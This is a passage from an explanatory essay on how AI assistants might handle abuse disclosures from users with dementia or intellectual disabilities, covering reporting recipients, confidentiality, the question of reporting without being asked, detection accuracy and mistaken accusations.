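NNEDV also says that AI tools have no emergency protocols. OpenAI's Trusted Contact is a partial exception, but a user who reports abuse should not expect it to respond.

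The guide's broadest warning is that advocates should keep any information out of commercial AI tools if a leak would endanger a survivor. It cites a federal court order that required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats under that order ended in September 2025, but another court could impose a similar one.

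If Ruth followed this advice strictly, she would never mention her son to the assistant. That is reasonable for someone who can find a hotline number and call it from a safe phone, but Ruth may not be able to do either. She already talks to the assistant every evening and is likely to tell it about him whatever anyone advises, so it is safer for the assistant to have a good way of responding than to treat her remark like any other.

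### The Sealed Mode proposal

Sealed Mode, proposed by Christakis, is the best-developed alternative to an ordinary saved chat. It would be a clearly labeled option for sensitive subjects such as health. The provider would not train its models on these conversations or use them for advertising. It would keep them for a strictly limited time, separate them from the user's other personalization and minimize staff access. Encryption would enforce some of these limits, so users would not have to rely entirely on the provider's promises.

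The proposal addresses existing gaps in privacy. Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five train on consumer chats by default and reserve the right to have people read conversations. Some reviewed chats can be kept for up to three years after the user deletes them. Many users confide in these services as they would in a doctor, but without the legal protection patients have.

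Sealed Mode would protect Ruth mainly from the company, but her immediate problem is her son. If he has her password, encryption does little to stop him unless reading the conversation also requires something he doesn't have. A clear label helps most users know when they are protected, but a conversation labeled as sealed in Ruth's history would show her son where to look.

Another of Christakis's recommendations would have to change for the same reason. He suggests that providers notify users, where feasible, when they send a conversation for human review. Most people would want this notice, but if Ruth shared a login with her son, he would see it too and learn that she had written something serious enough for the company to check.

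Sealed Mode's separate personalization would keep Ruth's report from influencing the answers her son gets about the gas bill, and its bans on training and advertising would block two other ways the report could leak. The limit on staff access needs an exception, because the channel exists so that a person can hear her. Christakis does not prescribe one technical design and acknowledges that his recommendations need testing. To turn Sealed Mode into a confidential reporting channel, a provider would still need to remove the visible label, connect the user to a human service and handle follow-up.

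### What the assistant must admit

Ruth can't make a sensible choice if the assistant overstates how safe she is. NNEDV distinguishes privacy, a person's control over their own information, from confidentiality, someone else's duty to protect what they have heard. A trained advocate may have that duty by law, but a consumer assistant normally doesn't, so it should not call itself confidential in the way a lawyer or counselor is.

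Before it connects her, the assistant could say:

> I won't save this on your account. Other people could still find out. The person you talk to may have to tell someone, to keep you safe. Do you want me to connect you?

The assistant can't detect whether anyone is listening at the door or her son has installed monitoring software on her phone. A court could order the company or the service to produce its records. The assistant also can't ensure that anyone will believe her, that help will arrive before her son comes home, or that he won't guess who reported him when an investigator contacts him.

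A full list of these dangers could frighten Ruth into silence, and she would probably lose track of it before the end. The short version covers the two facts most likely to affect her decision, that her son might find out and that the helper might have to tell someone. If she asks for more, the assistant should answer truthfully. For example, if she asks, "Will he know it was me?", it should say that he might.

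## Who should receive the report, and what if it is mistaken?

The woman who answers Ruth's call may have to pass on what she hears, depending on whom she works for. A nursing home ombudsman is not allowed to report abuse unless the resident agrees, while a police officer does not need anyone's agreement. The choice of recipient also affects how soon Ruth's son finds out. The table describes six possible recipients in the United States, though many details vary by state law.

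| Recipient | Can it act without the guardian's consent? | What must it keep confidential? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult protective services (APS) | Generally yes | Personal information, as state and federal law require | Eligibility varies by state |
| Police | Yes | Little by default, since a report may become evidence | Hard to stop once it starts |
| The court that appointed the guardian | Yes | Usually little from the guardian, who can answer the complaint | No role if no court appointed the proxy |
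| Long-term care ombudsman | Yes, for complaints | The identity of the resident and whoever complained | Mostly serves people in care facilities |
| Protection and advocacy agency | Yes for interviews, but it must usually contact the guardian before getting records | The identity of clients and of people who report abuse | May decline cases outside its priorities |
| A person chosen in advance | Yes | Usually nothing | May tell the abuser |

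### Adult protective services and the police

APS is the obvious recipient because it investigates the abuse of adults. Every state has a program, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the programs have no uniform definition of whom they serve. In Connecticut and Rhode Island, APS covers only older adults, according to the Administration for Community Living, so a report about a 30-year-old with an intellectual disability would have to go to another agency. Some programs also don't investigate certain phone scams by strangers. Those programs would investigate Ruth's son but might not investigate Martin, the man she met online.

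New federal rules set minimum standards for APS. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, APS should respond in person within 24 hours when someone faces an immediate risk of death, irreparable harm or a significant loss of money, and within seven days in other cases. *45 C.F.R. § 1324.405* requires programs to accept reports at any hour, including by at least one online method, so an assistant could connect Ruth to APS at night. States have until May 8, 2028 to comply, according to the APS Technical Assistance Resource Center's *Adult Protective Services Final Rule*, so Ruth can't yet count on these standards in every state.

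A report doesn't guarantee help. In fiscal year 2023, APS provided services to only 45.6% of the people whose maltreatment it had confirmed. Ruth's son will also learn of the investigation when someone interviews him, even if nobody tells him who reported him.

The police can come sooner and can enter a home in an emergency, so they are the right recipient if Ruth's son is hitting her. If he has only kept her bank card, a police visit may frighten her more than he does.

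### The ombudsman and the advocacy agency

If Ruth lived in a nursing home, she could go to the long-term care ombudsman, a state official whose staff and volunteers handle residents' complaints. Residents with guardians can use the ombudsman program too, according to the Administration for Community Living's *Long-Term Care Ombudsman FAQ*. The program can investigate a harmful decision that a guardian made with a care provider. With the resident's consent, it can also refer the resident to a lawyer to revoke a power of attorney, or give information to the court that oversees a guardianship. A program may also serve people in their own homes, but not with the federal money meant for residents of facilities.

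Ombudsmen have the strictest confidentiality rule of the six. They may not report suspected abuse without informed consent, even if state law says otherwise. A USC fact sheet (2025) explains that they therefore cannot be mandatory reporters, people the law requires to report abuse. Congress wanted residents to have somewhere safe to raise a concern without setting off an investigation.

A checklist from the National Long-Term Care Ombudsman Resource Center (2026) says that when a resident cannot communicate consent, the ombudsman relies on her representative unless there is reasonable cause to doubt that person. If the representative is not acting in her best interest, only the head of the state program can approve disclosing information that identifies her. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, ombudsmen may visit any resident, but they normally need consent from the resident or her representative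 to read her records.

Each state also has a protection and advocacy agency, which defends the rights of people with disabilities. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, the law on developmental disabilities lets the agency investigate abuse that someone reports or that it has probable cause to believe occurred. The Code of Federal Regulations defines probable cause as a reasonable ground for belief, which can rest on an investigator's experience of similar cases. In an Alabama case from the 1990s, a U.S. Court of Appeals held that one anonymous phone call about residents' deaths was enough. A call through an assistant could presumably be enough too.

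A federal rule (Federal Register, 2015) gives these agencies an unusual power to meet people privately. An investigator may interview a disabled adult alone and generally doesn't have to name the person in advance. The agency must keep confidential the identity of anyone who reports abuse.

Getting records is less discreet. If the adult has a guardian, the agency must first make a good-faith effort to contact the guardian and offer help, which would warn an abusive guardian. It can get the records without the guardian's consent only if the guardian refuses or fails to give it. The agency can skip this step if it has probable cause to believe that the person's health or safety is in serious and immediate jeopardy. The records are then due within 24 hours instead of three business days.

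These powers would suit an adult with an intellectual disability better than they suit Ruth. Her dementia began too late in life to count as a developmental disability, although the same agencies run programs for people with other disabilities.

### The court and a person Ruth chooses

The court that appointed a guardian can remove him, which neither APS nor an ombudsman can do. But a formal complaint is hard to keep from the guardian, who will normally have a right to answer it. If Ruth's son acts under a power of attorney, no court is supervising him. Someone would have to start a case, or Ruth could revoke the document if she still has the capacity.

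Suppose Ruth named her sister in advance to receive a report. Her sister could drive over tonight, take Ruth home with her and call APS in the morning. But she could also phone Ruth's son and ask him what is going on. Friends and relatives usually have no duty of confidentiality, so they are better as a second recipient, whom the helper contacts only if Ruth agrees.

The best first recipient is probably a helpline that follows a rule like the ombudsman's. Its staff would listen, explain her options and share nothing without Ruth's consent unless she was in immediate danger. If she wanted an investigation, they could connect her to APS on the same call.

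This is a proposal, and a private helpline could not promise as much confidentiality as an ombudsman can, because the federal exemption from state reporting laws covers ombudsmen but not private helplines. The plan for Thursday has a similar problem, because in most states the nurse at Ruth's clinic would have to report suspected abuse whether or not Ruth agreed. The woman on the phone should tell Ruth this before arranging the meeting.

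### Should the assistant report abuse unasked?

People disagree more about what the assistant should do when Ruth has not asked for help. It might hear a blow and a scream, or she might mention that her son locks her in at night.

The argument for reporting abuse without being asked relies mainly on cases too urgent to wait. *If You See Something, Say Something*, a 2021 law article by Zenor, describes a future home AI that is always present and could notice violence that no neighbor hears. Victims may be in denial about abuse, and professionals bound by confidentiality can often break it when someone faces imminent harm. Protected people have an even stronger claim to this help because some may never ask for it, such as a woman who can't use a phone and whose son tells her every day that nobody else would have her.

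Zenor also compares home AI to a guest. People who invite one in, knowing that it can report them, accept the risk that it will. This comparison fits Ruth less well, because her family installed the speaker and she may not remember what it can do.

The argument against reporting starts with consent. Ruth may know that her son is stealing from her and still prefer living with him to living in a nursing home. An assistant that reports him anyway makes that decision for her, much as an overbearing guardian would.

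Retaliation is a more immediate danger. Zenor recounts a 2017 case in Albuquerque in which a man was threatening his girlfriend with a gun when 911 dispatchers phoned the house. According to news reports, he saw the number on the caller ID, attacked her and held her hostage. She survived. Investigators thought an Amazon Echo had placed the original call, and police recordings captured the woman saying "Alexa, call 911", but Amazon disputes that the device could have made the call. The case shows how a well-meant call back can put a victim in more danger, although the Echo did not decide to report anyone.

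Calling the police has other risks. Zenor notes that officers who enter a home may find drugs and treat a health problem as a crime. Many also lack the training to calm someone with a mental illness, and trying to do so can lead to more violence.

People may also stop confiding in an assistant that can report them. If Ruth learned that the speaker might call the authorities, she might never mention her son to it again. She would lose her evening company, and the assistant could no longer offer her help. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

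The case for acting without consent is strong when someone's life is in immediate danger, and the federal rules on advocacy agencies already make an exception of this kind. The case is much weaker when there is time to ask. If Ruth is on the floor and doesn't answer, waiting could kill her, but if she says that her son has her card, waiting until she is alone to ask what she wants will usually do little harm.

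Under a reasonable policy, the assistant would never report anyone to an agency on its own. In ordinary cases, it would offer Ruth a person to talk to. If she refused, it would accept that, but it could offer again another day. If it detected signs of immediate danger to life and she could not respond, it would connect a trained person, who would decide whether to send emergency services. Nobody should call the house first to check.

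This policy still relies on software to detect emergencies because the alternative is to ignore a scream, although NNEDV's guide for advocates calls it dangerous to let AI judge urgency. Zenor suggests letting customers opt in to reporting, but the emergency rule, like the confidential channel, should apply to every user.

### Do mandatory-reporting laws cover AI companies?

Most mandatory-reporting laws probably do not cover the company behind Ruth's assistant. The federal APS rule defines a mandated reporter as someone who works with an adult in the course of professional duties and whom state law requires to report, according to the National Adult Protective Services Association's *2024 ACL APS Regulations Suggested Tool for Assessing Compliance* (2024). Whether the company must report therefore depends on state law, and the definition fits a nurse much better than a software company.

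Zenor concluded in 2021 that a commercial AI system would have no duty to report unless a state punished any failure to report abuse. In such a state, the duty would probably fall on the company. An employee who read Ruth's conversation seems more likely to be held responsible than the software that processed it. A reviewer with a clinical license might have a duty to report in other states too.

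Zenor makes an exception for a health care facility's future AI counselor, which could have the same duties as a human one. A company could also create a duty for itself by promising in its terms of service to report abuse. Internet companies already have to report child sexual abuse material, so lawmakers could write a similar rule for the abuse of adults. States have passed several chatbot laws since 2021, and a company would need to check the current law in each state where it operates.

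### How well do assistants recognize abuse?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models recognize abuse well when someone describes it clearly. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* tested GPT-4 and Claude on written cases based on people's experiences. Both models identified the main risk in every case. Their severity ratings agreed most with human ratings for partner violence and least for suicide and self-harm. The researchers caution that models may miss subtler signs and that the study did not test safety in real use.

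An assistant can recognize abuse and still respond badly. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) tested several models on high-risk disclosures, including one from a woman who has bruises after fights with her husband, who tells her she is overreacting. Across the prompts, ChatGPT expressed empathy in every response and Meta's Llama in about a third, but empathy is a limited measure of safety. One reply to the woman gave a hotline number, which would help many people but might be useless to Ruth if she couldn't call it in private.

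*Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) asked child safety experts to compare pairs of chatbot replies to invented messages from children. In one message, a child with constant stomach pain says the family doesn't go to doctors. Only one of the two replies told the child to turn to a trusted adult. The researchers picked pairs that differed in this way, so the comparison can't show how often chatbots leave the advice out. The standard advice to tell someone she trusts could harm Ruth, because she may trust the person taking her money.

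Specialized systems may do better. According to *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), the National Domestic Violence Hotline now recommends Ruth, a chatbot built for survivors of partner violence. For that paper, researchers collected survivors' questions about abuse through technology and had experts rate models' answers. Human specialists are scarce, and the researchers knew of only three US clinics for this kind of abuse.

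None of these four studies appears to have tested people with dementia or adults with intellectual disabilities. Ruth, the invented example, is unlikely to type a clear account of what happened, and good scores on written cases are weak evidence of how often an assistant would notice a passing remark.

### Why fewer than half the alerts are right

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when few people disclose abuse. Suppose that an assistant has 10,000 users and 100 of them disclose abuse in a given month. The detector catches 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 users, which is 99 people. The share of its alerts that are right is:

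90 ÷ (90 + 99) ≈ 0.48

Of the 189 alerts, more than half (99) do not concern a real disclosure. If every alert went straight to APS, investigators would contact those 99 households unnecessarily. In fiscal year 2023, the 52 APS programs that reported staffing had about 9,000 hotline workers and investigators in total, while programs nationwide investigated cases involving more than 876,000 people. False alarms would leave these workers less time for people in real danger.

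Human review would help. Suppose trained reviewers forward 90% of the real disclosures they see and 10% of the false alarms.

| | Detector alone | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| Real disclosures passed on | 90 | 81 |
| False alarms passed on | 99 | About 10 |
| Real disclosures missed | 10 | 19 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 48% | About 89% |

The reviewers remove most of the false alarms, but they also reject the alarms for nine people who had disclosed abuse. They have to read private conversations, including those of 99 people who disclosed nothing. The results depend heavily on the 1% false-alarm rate applying to a whole month. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of daily conversations, about a quarter of ordinary users would trigger at least one false alarm in a given month.

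The confidential channel's opening question is a better first check, because the user answers it and no employee has to read the conversation. Most of the 99 people the detector flagged by mistake could say no and carry on, and the 10 people it missed would still have the help button.

These calculations cover only whether the detector recognized a disclosure. Someone can clearly describe abuse that never happened, and improving the detector would not correct that.

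### When the accusation is wrong

Ruth may sincerely accuse her son of something he did not do, and her certainty is weak evidence that she is right. Delusions of theft are a well-known symptom of dementia. A person may put her purse somewhere safe, forget where, and conclude that whoever visited last took it.

An assistant can also misunderstand an accurate statement. "He used to lock me in the bedroom" might refer to a husband who died 20 years ago, and "that boy is robbing me blind" might be a joke about a card game. The assistant could also mistake a scream in a television drama for a real one.

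APS figures don't show how often reports are mistaken. In fiscal year 2023, investigators confirmed maltreatment for 303,338 people, or 34.6% of those investigated. The rest had an unsubstantiated or inconclusive result. The National Adult Protective Services Association's *2024 ACL APS Regulations Comparison* (2024) defines inconclusive as having too little evidence to decide, so inconclusive reports shouldn't be counted as false.

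Confirmation rates also vary widely between states. Virginia's APS confirmed 44% of the 29,443 reports it investigated in 2024, according to *Adult Protective Services 2024 At a Glance* (2025), a summary from the state's aging and rehabilitation department (DARS). Utah confirmed only about 5%, judging by a report from Fox 13, a local television station, which compared the state with an older national average of about 29%. Differences in how truthful people are seem unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two states. Advocates in Utah suspected understaffing and high caseloads.

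Many of these cases involve no accusation. In Virginia, 60% of the confirmed reports concerned self-neglect and only 17% financial exploitation. An investigator therefore can't use these figures to estimate how likely it is that Ruth's son took her card.

A mistaken report can still do serious harm. A paid aide might lose her job while the agency investigates, and some states put people on a registry if investigators confirm a report against them. Ruth's son might be doing her shopping, washing and night care without pay. If an investigator treats him as a thief over a card that had slipped behind the radiator, he may stop, and Ruth would lose most of her help.

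The person who takes the report can reduce this harm. She should write down Ruth's own words, without turning "I can't find my card" into "my son stole my card". She can ask when Ruth last saw the card and whether anyone else has noticed it missing. An investigator could later ask the bank whether anyone had used the card, which would be fairer than starting with an accusation.

### When nobody believes a true accusation

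The opposite mistake is to dismiss a true report because of Ruth's diagnosis. If her son is stealing from her and knows about delusions of theft, he can explain her report away by telling the doctor, the bank and his cousin that she accuses everybody, which may be true.

Memory problems can also make a true account sound false. Ruth may say that her son took the card on Monday, then that it was last week, then that her late husband was there. Her son may still have taken the card, even if she is wrong about when it happened and who was there. An adult with an intellectual disability may have similar trouble with dates and may agree too readily with the person asking. An interviewer who suggests answers could make a true report useless.

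An assistant should therefore never lower the priority of a report because the user has dementia or has made the same accusation before. If Ruth has wrongly accused her son of theft nine times, the tenth accusation deserves the same few questions. Helpline staff should use her earlier calls to understand her and should not screen her out because of them.

Suppose an investigator visits Ruth and finds the card in her coat pocket. The case should stay open, because the bank's records show three cash withdrawals of $200 that week, all after ten at night, when Ruth was in bed. She was wrong about where the card was, but someone had still been using it. Her son might have taken the money, or he might have paid a roofer in cash and forgotten to say so. The investigator should ask him for the receipts and speak to Ruth again without him in the room.
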